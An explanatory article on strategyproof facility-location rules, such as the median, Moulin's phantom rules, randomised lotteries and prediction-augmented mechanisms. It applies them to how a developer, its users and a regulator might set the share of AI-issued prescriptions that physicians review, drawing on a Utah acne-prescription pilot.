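# Strategyproof facility-location rules as a model for AI deployment decisions, and the limits of ruling out payments

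## What is a strategyproof facility-location rule?

A facility-location rule is a procedure for choosing one point on a line when several parties want it in different places. The name comes from the standard example, in which a town plans to build a library on a long street. Every household wants it close to home, and the town asks the households where they live before it picks a site. Economists and computer scientists use the same model for other decisions. *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) treats the line as a scale of income tax rates, and *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) mentions the temperature of a classroom. A rule is strategyproof if no party can get a result it likes better by giving a false answer.

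The company that built an AI system, the people who use it and the agency that regulates it may agree that a human should check some of its output but disagree about how much. If they use a rule that sets the percentage based on what each party reports, each must decide whether to report the percentage it actually prefers.

### The prescription example

Suppose an AI service issues prescriptions, and three parties must agree on what share a physician reviews before the patient receives anything. The developer wants 10%, the users want 30% and the regulator wants 80%.

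These figures are hypothetical, but a similar service exists. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI system that analyses photographs of a patient's face and prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Physician review loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a human. To move to the next stage, the company needs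 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The state and the company settled that schedule by agreement, not by a voting rule. The parties to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) are the office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing, and the company with its subsidiary. Patients are not a party. The agreement incorporates the company's final proposal and safety protocol, and any amendment to the proposal needs the signatures of all the parties. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an applicant may propose safety benchmarks, which the office and the regulating agency must approve, and most applicants go through several rounds of revision before anyone signs. Practising physicians and dermatologists reviewed the design before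 approval, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the office's director told KSL that members of the medical licensing board helped develop it.

Utah's schedule was negotiated, and facility-location theory studies what would happen if a formula replaced the negotiation. The example is also simpler than the pilot. In Utah, the share of prescriptions that a physician approves in advance drops from 100% to zero in a single step, while review after the fact continues. The example includes only the share reviewed in advance and lets it take any value from 0% to 100%.

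### Peaks, costs and reports

The setting is the adjustable feature, and a party's peak is the value of the setting it likes best. The peaks here are 10, 30 and 80. A party has single-peaked preferences if moving the setting further from its peak, in either direction, always makes the party worse off. The regulator, whose peak is 80, therefore prefers 60 to 40 and 85 to 95.

Single-peakedness alone doesn't determine whether the regulator prefers 60 or 95, since they lie on opposite sides of its peak. The basic facility-location model settles this by measuring loss as distance. If the outcome is *y*, a party with peak *x* has a loss of |*y* − *x*|. The regulator's peak is 80, so its loss is 15 at 95 and 20 at 60, and it prefers 95.

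A rule (called a "mechanism" in much of the literature) is a fixed function that takes one report from each party and returns one outcome. The parties know the function before they report. Their peaks are private, so nobody else can confirm that the regulator wants 80 and not 100.

### Why the average fails

The obvious rule, taking the average, lets the regulator gain by exaggerating. With honest reports the outcome is (10 + 30 + 80) / 3 = 40, which is 40 points from the 80 the regulator wants. If the regulator reports 100 instead, the average rises to 46.7 and the distance falls to 33.3, a gain of 6.7 points.

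The developer and the users can do the same. If the developer alone reports 0, the average falls to 36.7, which is closer to its peak of 10. If the users alone report 0, the average is exactly 30, their peak. How far a party should exaggerate depends on what the others report. If the users expect the developer to report 0 and the regulator to stay honest, their best report is 10. Under the average, parties can therefore gain both by lying and by correctly guessing what the others will report.

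*Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2021) identifies the equilibrium of this process, meaning a set of reports from which no party can gain by changing its own report alone. In the example, the developer and the users both report 0, the regulator reports 100, and the average is 33.3. The developer and the users would like it lower and the regulator would like it higher, but each is already reporting the most extreme value allowed. In general, when everyone manipulates the average, the outcome is the median of a list that combines the true peaks with a set of evenly spaced fixed points, which for three parties are 33.3 and 66.7.

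Manipulation does not always make the outcome worse. In the example, the distances from 33.3 to the three true peaks add up to 73.3, compared with 80 for the honest average of 40. But reports of 0, 0 and 100 give the designer almost no information about what the parties want, and a party that stays honest while the others exaggerate is at a disadvantage. If the regulator still reported 80 and the other two responded as well as they could, the outcome would be 30 instead of 33.3, which is further from the regulator's peak. A median with fixed points added reaches the same 33.3 from honest reports, so it is hard to see any benefit in a rule that reaches it through false ones.

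### Why the median holds

The median rule picks the middle report, here 30. The regulator, whose peak is 80, cannot gain by misreporting. Any report above 30 leaves the median unchanged, and a lower report moves it further from 80. For example, if the regulator reports 20, the median of 10, 20 and 30 is 20. The developer, whose peak is 10, cannot gain either, because reports below 30 change nothing and a report of 50 raises the outcome to 50. The users already get their peak, so they cannot do better.

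The same argument covers any number of parties and any set of peaks. As Chan and colleagues explain, a party can shift the median only by reporting a point on the opposite side of it from its own peak, and then the median moves away from that peak. (With an even number of parties the designer needs a convention, for example always taking the lower of the two middle reports.)

In symbols, write *f* for the rule and *x* for a party's true peak. The rule is strategyproof if, for every party, every false report *x′* and every combination of reports by the others,

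|*f*(*x*, others) − *x*| ≤ |*f*(*x′*, others) − *x*|.

This condition is demanding because it must hold for "every combination of reports by the others". Honesty must be a best reply whether the others report honestly, lie or answer at random. A party therefore doesn't need to predict the others' reports. The median also meets a stronger condition, group strategyproofness, under which no coalition can misreport so that all its members gain. The developer and the regulator, for instance, want to move the outcome in opposite directions, so no joint misreport can benefit both.

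### Scoring an outcome

A rule can elicit honest reports and still choose bad outcomes. For example, a rule that always returns 50, whatever anyone reports, is strategyproof. We therefore also need a way to measure how good the outcomes are, and the literature mostly uses two measures. The total cost is the sum of the parties' distances from the outcome, and the maximum cost is the largest of those distances.

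| Outcome | Developer's cost | Users' cost | Regulator's cost | Total cost | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (median) | 20 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 40 (average) | 30 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 45 (midpoint of the two extremes) | 35 | 15 | 35 | 85 | 35 |

The median has the smallest total distance from the parties' peaks. Moving the outcome from 30 to 31 brings it one point closer to the regulator's peak but one point further from both the developer's and the users'. Moving it to 29 helps only the developer and hurts the other two by a point each. The midpoint between the lowest and highest peaks, 45, minimises the largest distance from any party's peak. But the midpoint rule is even easier to manipulate than the average. By reporting 100, the regulator can move the outcome from 45 to 55, ten points closer to its own peak.

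So a designer who cares most about the worst-off party cannot adopt the midpoint and expect honest reports. The designer can use the median and accept a maximum cost of 50 where 35 was possible, or about 1.43 times the lowest achievable cost. The approximation ratio of a rule is the largest value, over all possible reports, of the rule's cost divided by the lowest achievable cost. A ratio of 1 means the rule is always optimal. The median's ratio is 1 for total cost and 2 for maximum cost.

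### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Reasonable strategyproof rules exist, which is a little surprising given a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975. The theorem applies to rules that choose one of at least three possible outcomes without using chance, when each party may rank the outcomes in any order. If such a rule picks an outcome whenever everyone ranks it first, then the rule is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship, in which one fixed party always gets its first choice.

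The median respects unanimity, has no dictator and resists manipulation. The theorem does not rule it out because the theorem assumes that parties may rank the options in any order, and single-peaked preferences exclude some orders. For example, three possible review shares of 10, 30 and 80 can be ranked in six ways. Single-peaked preferences exclude the two rankings that put 30 last, because 30 lies between the other two and a party's satisfaction falls steadily on either side of its peak.

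The median rule is no longer strategyproof if one of those rankings is allowed. A regulator might like 80 best, 10 second and 30 least, perhaps because it thinks patients will trust a service with partial review too much but will be on their guard with one that has hardly any. Suppose the other two parties report 10 and 30. If the regulator reports 80, the median is 30, the outcome it likes least. If it falsely reports 10, the median is 10, which it prefers. With single-peaked preferences, a party cannot gain by misreporting, because a false report either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from the party's peak on the same side.

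The economist Hervé Moulin built on this observation in 1980 by identifying every strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences. Aziz and colleagues describe single-peakedness as one of the key restrictions that get around the theorem. But the median's guarantee covers only parties with single-peaked preferences, which excludes the regulator in the last paragraph, even though the regulator's view is not absurd.

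### Approximate mechanism design without money

Before Procaccia and Tennenholtz, two research traditions had each worked on half of the problem. Computer scientists designed rules that get participants to report truthfully by charging or paying them. When they accepted a suboptimal outcome, the usual reason was that the optimal one took too long to compute. Economists had long designed rules without payments, such as those for matching students to schools or kidneys to patients, but they tended to judge outcomes by properties that either hold or fail. The best known is Pareto efficiency, which requires that no other outcome be at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

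Pareto efficiency is a weak test on a line. Every review share from 10 to 80 is Pareto efficient in the example, because any move within that range brings the outcome closer to one party and further from another. Always adopting the highest report and always adopting the median both pass, though the total distance from the parties' preferred shares is 120 under the first rule and 70 under the second.

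Approximate mechanism design without money, a programme first circulated in 2008, gives up some of the quality of the outcome to get truthful reports without payments, and measures the loss with the approximation ratio. Computing the best outcome is trivial in this setting. If the parties are at 10 and 80, it is the midpoint, but they would not report those positions truthfully if the midpoint were the rule. The ratio therefore measures only the loss from requiring truthful reports, with none of it due to computational difficulty.

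For the prescription service, how much the parties lose by using a strategyproof rule depends on how the outcome is measured. They lose nothing in total cost, because the median minimizes it. But the median leaves the regulator 50 points from its peak, while the outcome with the lowest maximum cost would leave no party more than 35 points away. On these particular peaks, using a rule that no party can game therefore raises the maximum cost by 15 points.

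Procaccia and Tennenholtz said their approach works only where decent strategyproof rules exist, so they studied highly structured problems, starting with single-peaked preferences. They ruled out payments on ethical, legal and practical grounds. Other researchers have since applied the approach to dividing items among claimants, assigning jobs to machines and choosing committees, but placing a single facility on a line remains its basic case.

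That case rests on assumptions that a deployment decision may not meet. The possible settings have a natural order, as percentages do. Each party has single-peaked preferences over them, which only that party knows and which the rule does not change. The set of parties is fixed, and each submits one report. Each point of distance from a party's preferred setting hurts every party equally; the total and maximum costs depend on this assumption, though the median's strategyproofness does not. No money changes hands, either under the rule or privately between the parties.

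## What do the rules guarantee when the decision is one number?

When the parties must agree on a single number, the theory is nearly complete. Researchers know every strategyproof rule and how close such a rule can come to the best outcome, whether "best" means the smallest total distance from the parties' preferred numbers or the smallest maximum distance. Chan and colleagues credit Procaccia and Tennenholtz with establishing these limits for one facility on a line.

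### The median and total cost

The median always has the lowest total distance to the peaks. To show this, we can pair the lowest peak with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. With an odd number of parties, the median peak is left unpaired. For each pair, the two distances to the outcome add up to at least the gap between the peaks, and to exactly that gap if the outcome lies between them. The median lies between the peaks of every pair, so it minimizes the sum for every pair, and its distance to the unpaired peak is zero. In the example, the only pair is 10 and 80, so the median's total distance is the gap between them, 70.

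A similar count shows that the median is group strategyproof. Suppose a coalition misreports and the median rises above 30. At least two of the three honest reports were at or below 30, and now at most one report is. So some member of the coalition with a true peak at or below 30 reported a number above 30, and the outcome moved away from that member's peak. The same argument applies in reverse if the median falls. At least one member therefore strictly loses whenever a coalition changes the median, which is slightly more than group strategyproofness requires.

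### Moulin's phantoms

The median is one of many strategyproof rules. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules under which each party reports only its peak, and found all the strategyproof ones that treat the parties alike. Each rule takes the *n* reports, adds *n* + 1 fixed numbers, and returns the median of all 2*n* + 1. According to Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, Border and Jordan later interpreted the fixed numbers as the peaks of "phantom" voters, a term still in use.

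These rules are strategyproof. Phantoms never change their reports, so a real party can still move the median only away from its peak. Showing that there are no other strategyproof rules is harder. When everyone else's reports are fixed, one party can reach a set of outcomes by varying its own report. Weymark shows that these outcomes form an interval if the rule is strategyproof and depends only on the peaks. An honest party must get the point of the interval closest to its peak, because otherwise it could reach that point by lying.

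In the example, the regulator faces reports of 10 and 30. Under the median, it can reach any outcome from 10 to 30, and an honest report of 80 results in 30, the closest of these to its peak. Under the average, it can reach any outcome from 13.3 to 46.7, but an honest report results in only 40. The point in an interval closest to a peak is the median of the peak and the interval's two ends. Weymark derives the general formula from this fact by adding parties one at a time. If the rule may treat parties differently, the formula has 2ⁿ adjustable numbers for *n* parties, or eight for three parties. If the rule must treat them alike, the formula has only the *n* + 1 phantoms, or four for three parties.

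Requiring Pareto efficiency leaves the designer two phantoms to choose instead of four. The outcome always lies between the lowest and highest phantoms, so if the lowest is at 20 and all three parties want 10, the rule returns 20, which is worse for everybody. An efficient rule therefore has one phantom at each end of the scale, where the two cancel out, and the designer chooses the other *n* − 1. Here are five choices for the prescription service.

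| Two phantoms at | Effect | Outcome | Total cost | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | lowest report wins | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| 0 and 100 | middle report wins | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 33.3 and 66.7 | phantoms evenly spaced | 33.3 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| 50 and 50 | 50, or the report nearest to 50 if all lie on one side of it | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| 100 and 100 | highest report wins | 80 | 120 | 70 |

Higher phantoms favour parties that want more review, so a designer could use them to give the regulator more power. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) notes that Moulin's characterisation also holds for group strategyproof rules, so protecting against coalitions requires no further restrictions on the rule.

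In the example, the users submit a single report. If a million users each reported separately, individual strategyproofness would mean very little. Hellwig (2021) shows that in a very large population every rule that treats people alike is individually strategyproof, even taking the average, because no single person can move the result. A patient group or trade association can still move it by telling its members what to answer. The rules that resist such coalitions work as a series of yes-or-no votes between neighbouring outcomes, such as 10% or 11%, then 11% or 12%, where the support required for each further step up never falls.

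### Maximum cost

The midpoint of the lowest and highest peaks minimises maximum cost, but a party at either extreme can gain by exaggerating, and sometimes it gets exactly what it wants. If the regulator's peak were 50 and the others reported 10 and 30, an honest report would produce 30 and a report of 90 would produce 50. (A suitable payment would remove the temptation.)

Without payments, a ratio of 2 is easy to achieve. Let *D* be the distance between the lowest and highest peaks. No outcome has a maximum cost below *D*/2, because its distances to those two peaks add up to at least *D*. Any outcome from the lowest peak to the highest is at most *D* from every party's peak, so a rule that always picks an outcome in that range has a ratio of at most 2. The median is one such rule, and always adopting the lowest report is another.

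Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule can have a ratio below 2. Suppose one did, and take two parties with peaks at 0 and 100. The lowest possible maximum cost is 50. An outcome at or beyond either peak has a maximum cost of at least 100, so the rule must return something strictly between the peaks, say 60. Now take two parties with peaks at 0 and 60. By the same reasoning, the outcome must be strictly between 0 and 60. But the party at 60 can report 100, which recreates the first case and moves the outcome to exactly 60. That party gains by lying, so the rule is not strategyproof. The same argument works for any other number strictly between 0 and 100 in place of 60, and adding parties at 0 doesn't affect it.

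Some designers will want a measure between the two extremes that counts everybody but gives more weight to large losses. Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2014), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, raise each distance to a power *p*, add the results and take the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 this is the total cost, and as *p* grows it approaches the maximum cost. They show that the median's ratio is 2^(1 − 1/*p*) and that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower one. For *p* = 2 the ratio is about 1.41, but on the example's peaks the median's cost is 53.9, only about 6% above the lowest possible cost of 51.0.

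### A lottery over three outcomes

A rule that uses chance can get below 2. The lottery that Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed picks the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. The maximum cost is *D* at either extreme and *D*/2 at the midpoint, so on average it is

¼·*D* + ¼·*D* + ½·(*D*/2) = ¾·*D*.

The best possible maximum cost is *D*/2, so the ratio is 3/2. In the example, the service's review share would be 10%, 45% or 80%, and the expected maximum cost is 52.5.

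The lottery is strategyproof even though it includes the midpoint. If the regulator reports 90 instead of its true peak of 80, the midpoint moves 5 points closer to that peak. The lottery picks the midpoint half the time, so the regulator gains 2.5 points on average. But the lottery picks the highest report a quarter of the time, and that report is now 10 points too high, so the regulator also loses 2.5 points on average. Its expected distance stays at 35. Under-reporting makes the regulator worse off. For example, a report of 70 raises its expected distance to 40.

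Exaggerating doesn't hurt the regulator, because its gain and loss cancel exactly, but it does hurt the others. If the regulator reports 100, its expected distance is still 35, but the developer's rises from 35 to 45 and the expected maximum cost rises from 52.5 to 62.5. Under the median, reporting 100 changes nothing for anyone. The lottery's 3/2 guarantee therefore depends on parties telling the truth when lying would neither help nor hurt them.

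The lottery also gives weaker protection, which Chan and colleagues call truthfulness in expectation. A party can't lower its average distance by lying, but it may regret its honesty after the draw. If the lottery picks the midpoint, the regulator will wish it had reported 100, which would have moved the midpoint from 45 to 55. The protection therefore holds only if the draw comes after the reports and nobody can predict it or demand another one.

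The lottery is group strategyproof in the sense that no coalition can make every member strictly better off, but side payments can still make a coalition worthwhile. Suppose the developer reports 20 and the regulator 70. The lottery then draws from 20, 45 and 70, which leaves the expected distance for each of them at 35 and reduces the users' from 25 to 20. The users could pay the other two a small sum to make these reports, and all three would gain. Procaccia and Tennenholtz defend their definition by arguing that where side payments are impossible, a party that doesn't strictly gain has no incentive to join a coalition. When payments are possible, the median resists coalitions better, because any coalition that moves it includes a member who loses.

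No strategyproof lottery has a ratio below 3/2. To prove this, suppose two parties have peaks at 40 and 60. The outcome's distances from the two peaks always add up to at least 20, so at least one party must expect a distance of at least 10. Suppose it is the party at 60. If that party reports 80 instead, the outcome must still be at least 10 points from 60 on average, or the party would gain from the false report. Now suppose the peaks really are 40 and 80. The reports are the same, so the lottery is the same. The maximum cost is 20 plus the outcome's distance from the midpoint, 60, so its expected value is at least 30, whereas choosing 60 would give 20. If it is the party at 40 that expects a distance of at least 10, the same argument works with a report of 20.

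### What a worst-case ratio tells a decision-maker

In the example, the lottery does worse than the median despite having the better guarantee. Its expected maximum cost is 52.5, compared with 50 for the median. The gap in total cost is wider, with an expected 95 for the lottery and 70 for the median.

The lottery's ratio is 3/2 unless all the reports coincide. The median's ratio varies between 1 and 2, depending on where the middle peak lies. With extremes of 10 and 80, the median has a lower maximum cost than the lottery when the users' peak is between 27.5 and 62.5, the middle half of the range. The users' peak of 30 is just inside that interval. If their peak were 20, the median's maximum cost would be 60, while the lottery's would still be 52.5.

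The median reaches its worst case when the middle party's peak is also one of the extremes, as with peaks of 10, 10 and 80. This could happen with an AI service, since a developer and its customers may well both prefer light review and only the regulator strict review. A designer who expects that pattern and cares most about the worst-off party should take the ratio of 2 seriously.

The ratio also doesn't show how large the excess maximum cost is. Two parties at 49 and 51 can produce a ratio of 2, and so can two parties at 0 and 100, but the excess is 1 point in the first case and 50 in the second. Rules with the same ratio can also differ in how equally they treat the parties. Always taking the lowest report, always taking the median, and placing both phantoms at 50 all have a ratio of 2 for maximum cost. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) compares the first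 two using the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone is equally well off. In the example, if a party's satisfaction is 100 minus its distance, the index is 0.22 under the lowest report, 0.14 under the median, and 0.06 with both phantoms at 50.

A worst-case ratio has the advantage of holding whatever the parties report. A regulator choosing a rule for services that do not yet exist may have no other basis for the choice. A designer with some idea of the parties' likely preferences can instead choose the phantoms that perform best on average. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, show how to do this for a planner who wants to maximise total welfare, and say that a similar method works for one who cares about the worst-off party.

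### Rules that take a prediction

Suppose the designer receives a prediction of the best outcome before anyone reports. Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*, ask how a strategyproof rule could use it. They judge such a rule by its consistency, which is its worst-case ratio when the prediction is correct, and its robustness, which is its worst-case ratio over all predictions.

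A rule that always adopts the prediction has a consistency of 1 but no limit on how badly it can do, since all the parties might want 10 when the prediction is 90. Agrawal and colleagues fix this with a rule called MinMaxP. If the prediction lies between the lowest and highest reports, MinMaxP returns the prediction. Otherwise it returns the report closest to the prediction. For maximum cost, its consistency is 1, because a correct prediction is the midpoint of the extremes and so always lies between them. Its robustness is 2, because the outcome never leaves the range of the reports, and this is no worse than the best deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee without a prediction.

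MinMaxP is strategyproof because it is a phantom rule with all *n* − 1 phantoms at the prediction. In the example, a correct prediction is 45, which gives the best possible maximum cost of 35. A prediction of 60 gives a maximum cost of 50, the same as the median. A prediction of 5 gives an outcome of 10 and a maximum cost of 70.

Chan, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction*, show that MinMaxP is the only deterministic strategyproof rule that treats the parties alike and has both consistency below 2 and any limit on its robustness. Suppose a designer who only partly trusts a prediction of 45 puts one phantom there and the other at 40. If the peaks turn out to be 40, 40 and 50, the prediction is exactly right, but the median of the three peaks and two phantoms is 40. Its maximum cost is 10 where 5 was possible, so the ratio is back to 2.

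The guarantee weakens gradually as the forecast gets worse. Define the error η as the distance between the forecast and the true midpoint, divided by the lowest achievable maximum cost. MinMaxP's ratio is at most 1 + min(1, η), and Chan, Lin and Wang prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule improves on this for any η. A designer can also run MinMaxP with probability 1 − *q* and the lottery with probability *q*, for a consistency of 1 + *q*/2 and a robustness of 2 − *q*/2. If the error could reach 1/2 (17.5 points in the example), no strategyproof rule guarantees a ratio better than 3/2, so the designer can simply use the lottery, which already guarantees 3/2.

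A prediction helps with only some objectives. On a line, the median already minimises the total distance to the values the parties want, so no prediction can improve on it, and MinMaxP can be much worse. If one party wants 10, 99 parties want 80 and the prediction is 10, MinMaxP returns 10 and the total distance is 99 times the minimum.

A designer might also want to leave the most distant party out of the calculation so that one outlier doesn't dominate. In the example, that would mean ignoring the regulator and aiming for 20, 10 points from both the developer and the users. Deligkas and colleagues prove that for this version of maximum cost, no deterministic strategyproof rule with bounded robustness can have consistency below 2, the ratio the median achieves without a prediction.

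Walsh (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions*, finds a problem with MinMaxP on scales with fixed ends, such as percentages. If the parties' peaks are 0 and 100 and the prediction is 0, MinMaxP returns 0, the worst possible outcome for the party at 100, whereas the midpoint would leave both parties half satisfied. Walsh's remedy is to move extreme predictions inwards before using them. If the rule treats any prediction below 25 as 25 and any above 75 as 75, the worst-off party always gets at least 40% of the satisfaction that the best outcome would give it. However, this adjustment can make the outcome worse when an extreme prediction is correct. With peaks of 0 and 10 and a correct prediction of 5, the adjusted rule returns 10, which is twice as far from the party at 0 as the best outcome, 5.

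### Who would supply the prediction?

In the example, whoever supplies the prediction to MinMaxP can produce any outcome from 10 to 80 by naming it. A developer asked for a forecast could get its peak by predicting 10, and a regulator could get its own by predicting 80, without either lying in its report. The proof of strategyproofness treats the prediction as fixed before the parties report, so the guarantee doesn't cover manipulation by a party that chooses the prediction.

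The parties may be able to skew the forecast even if they have no direct control over it. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of algorithms that use predictions, warns that an agent who understands a predictor may manipulate its inputs, so that the size of the error depends on the agents' strategies. The developer of a prescription service would probably hold most of the data on how the service performs and how its customers behave. If the forecast were based on reports about earlier services, a party that expected to take part again could also exaggerate its current report to shift a later forecast. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this because it covers only a single decision.

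In these theorems, the supplier also has to predict the midpoint of what the parties want, which may not be a medically sound level of review. If the parties' peaks were 10%, 30% and 80%, the midpoint would be 45%. If a panel of physicians recommended 60% on safety grounds, its recommendation would count as an error of 15 points under the theory, even if 60% were the safest choice.

An independent forecaster would be easy to check, because once honest reports are in, anyone can compute the true midpoint and compare it with the forecast. *Mechanism design augmented with output advice* (2024) proposes judging advice by the quality of the outcome it recommends instead of its prediction error. With either test, people could see from past results whether a forecaster kept favouring one side.

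The designer can also write a fixed number into the rule instead of using a forecaster. With the number set at 50, MinMaxP becomes the rule with both phantoms at 50. Its maximum cost is never more than twice the lowest possible, and Walsh shows that the worst-off party always gets at least two-thirds of the satisfaction that the best outcome would give it. No deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee on either measure. For the prescription service, the outcome would be 50 and the maximum cost would be 40, which is lower than under the median or the lottery. The parties would still have to accept 50 before they knew which of them it would favour.

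## What changes when the decision is more than one number?

An AI service has many settings besides the share of prescriptions that a physician reviews first. Suppose the parties must also agree on coverage, meaning the share of medical conditions for which the service may prescribe. The developer wants 10% review and 60% coverage, the users want 30% and 90%, and the regulator wants 80% and 20%. Each party's peak is now a package of two values.

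On a chart with review on one axis and coverage on the other, each package is a point. A party's loss is usually measured as the straight-line distance from its peak to the outcome, which gives a unit of coverage the same weight as a unit of review.

### The coordinate-wise median

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle report for each setting separately. The middle review share is 30 and the middle coverage is 60, so the outcome is (30, 60). Nobody proposed this package, which combines the users' review share with the developer's coverage.

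The rule is strategyproof because a party can't bring the outcome closer to its peak on either setting by lying, just as it can't on a line. Lying therefore can't shorten the straight-line distance between the outcome and the party's peak. The rule is still strategyproof if a party cares much more about one setting than the other, provided the review share it wants doesn't depend on the coverage.

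In the example, the median is 20 points from the developer's peak, 30 from the users' and 64.0 from the regulator's, or 114.0 in total. The lowest possible total is 112.4, at about (25.7, 65.7), so the median's total is 1.5% above the minimum. The median always minimises the total distance when there is one setting, but it can fail to do so when there are two.

### The point of least total distance

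A designer might prefer to choose the geometric median directly, which is the point with the least total distance to the parties' reports, but parties can manipulate it. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe it as the balance point when every party pulls the outcome towards its report with the same force, however far away the report is. A party can't pull harder by exaggerating, but it can change the direction of its pull by reporting a different point.

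The users' peak of (30, 90) lies almost directly above the balance point at (25.7, 65.7). If the users report (37, 90) instead, their pull tilts to the right, and the balance point moves to about (31.3, 66.3). That is 23.7 points from their true peak, compared with 24.7 if they report honestly. The outcome shifts easily in this direction because it moves almost directly away from the developer's peak, so the direction of the developer's pull hardly changes. The regulator's pull doesn't turn much either, because its peak is far away.

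The users gain only one point, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the gain has no general limit. For any factor, there are reports that would let a party bring the outcome that many times closer to its peak. In their construction the other reports lie almost along one line, and the party gains by moving its own report towards that line. If everyone did this, the reports would become more polarised than the parties' real views. When many parties' reports come independently from one distribution, the possible gain usually has a limit that depends on the distribution.

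### How far the median can fall short

With two settings, the coordinate-wise median's approximation ratio for total distance is √2, or about 1.41. To see why the ratio can't be higher, suppose we measured a party's loss by adding its distances on the two settings, so that a package 30 points off on review and 40 on coverage would count as a loss of 70 instead of 50. The coordinate-wise median minimises the total of these sums because it minimises the total distance on each setting. Each party's sum is at least its straight-line distance and at most √2 times that distance. The median's total straight-line distance is therefore at most √2 times the lowest possible.

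The ratio comes close to √2 when two large groups disagree and a single party decides the median. Suppose 50 parties want (20, 20), 50 want (80, 80) and one wants (20, 80). All but one want review to match coverage. But 51 of the 101 reports put review at 20, and 51 put coverage at 80, so the median is (20, 80), the package that only one party wanted. The total distance is 6,000, compared with 4,285 at (50, 50). *Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, 2026) uses an example with the same structure to show that the result depends on how the designer chooses the axes.

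Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that with two settings and an odd number of parties, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats the parties alike has a lower ratio than the coordinate-wise median (*Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, 2020).

For *d* settings, the argument above gives a limit of √*d*, or 10 when there are 100 settings. Researchers had generally assumed the true ratio grew at about this rate. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d*, showed that it never exceeds √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.547, however many settings there are. They also found examples that approach this figure as the number of settings grows. The result matters most for decisions with very many settings, such as choosing the parameters of a reward model learned from people's ratings.

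Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, shows that a designer has little freedom to do better. The paper considers strategyproof rules that treat the parties alike and return any package that they all report. If every report shifts by the same amount, the outcome must shift with them, and no single party can move it arbitrarily far. Jia proves that every such rule has the same form, and calls this a rigidity theorem. The designer fixes a set of perpendicular axes and a rank for each axis, such as second lowest, and on each axis the rule takes the reported value with that rank. The result is strong because the conditions don't require a rule to handle the axes separately.

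The theorem helps show that the median is the best choice of rank. Reversing an axis turns the second-lowest report into the second-highest but leaves all distances unchanged, so the reversed rule has the same approximation ratio. The outcomes of all the reversed rules form the corners of a box, and the median lies inside it. Total distance inside a box is never higher than at its worst corner, so the median's ratio can't be higher than that of the other rules. Jia concludes that the coordinate-wise median has the lowest ratio of any deterministic strategyproof rule that treats the parties alike, for three or more parties and any number of settings.

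A rule that favours one party can sometimes achieve a lower ratio. With four parties and at least three settings, counting one party's report twice lowers the ratio from at least 1.488 to √2 (about 1.414). Jia proves that this advantage disappears as the number of parties grows, so no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 1.547 for every number of parties and settings.

### Turning the axes at random

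With two settings, a rule that uses chance can achieve a ratio below √2. Barak's rule rotates the axes by a random angle, takes the median along each new axis and converts the result back into a package. Its expected ratio is exactly 4/π, or about 1.27. In the argument for √2, the sum of the distances along the axes was at most √2 times the straight-line distance. When the axes point in a random direction, the sum is 4/π times that distance on average.

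In the example with 101 parties, turning the axes by 45° solves the problem. One axis then measures coverage plus review, and the other coverage minus review. Their medians are 100 and 0, which gives the point (50, 50). Turning the axes doesn't always help, though. For the three original parties, the same angle gives (25, 75) and a total distance of 114.8, slightly more than the ordinary median's 114.0.

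A party can't gain by misreporting at any angle, so this rule never leaves a party wishing it had lied, as the lottery for maximum cost on a line can. But the guarantee depends on the party caring equally about both settings. At 45°, a regulator that cared twice as much about review as about coverage would gain by reporting (90, 30) instead of (80, 20). The outcome would move to (35, 85), giving the regulator ten more points of review, which it wanted, and ten more of coverage, which it didn't. Under the ordinary coordinate-wise median, this regulator can't gain by lying. That seems a good reason to prefer the ordinary median for deployment decisions, where the parties are unlikely to weigh every setting equally.

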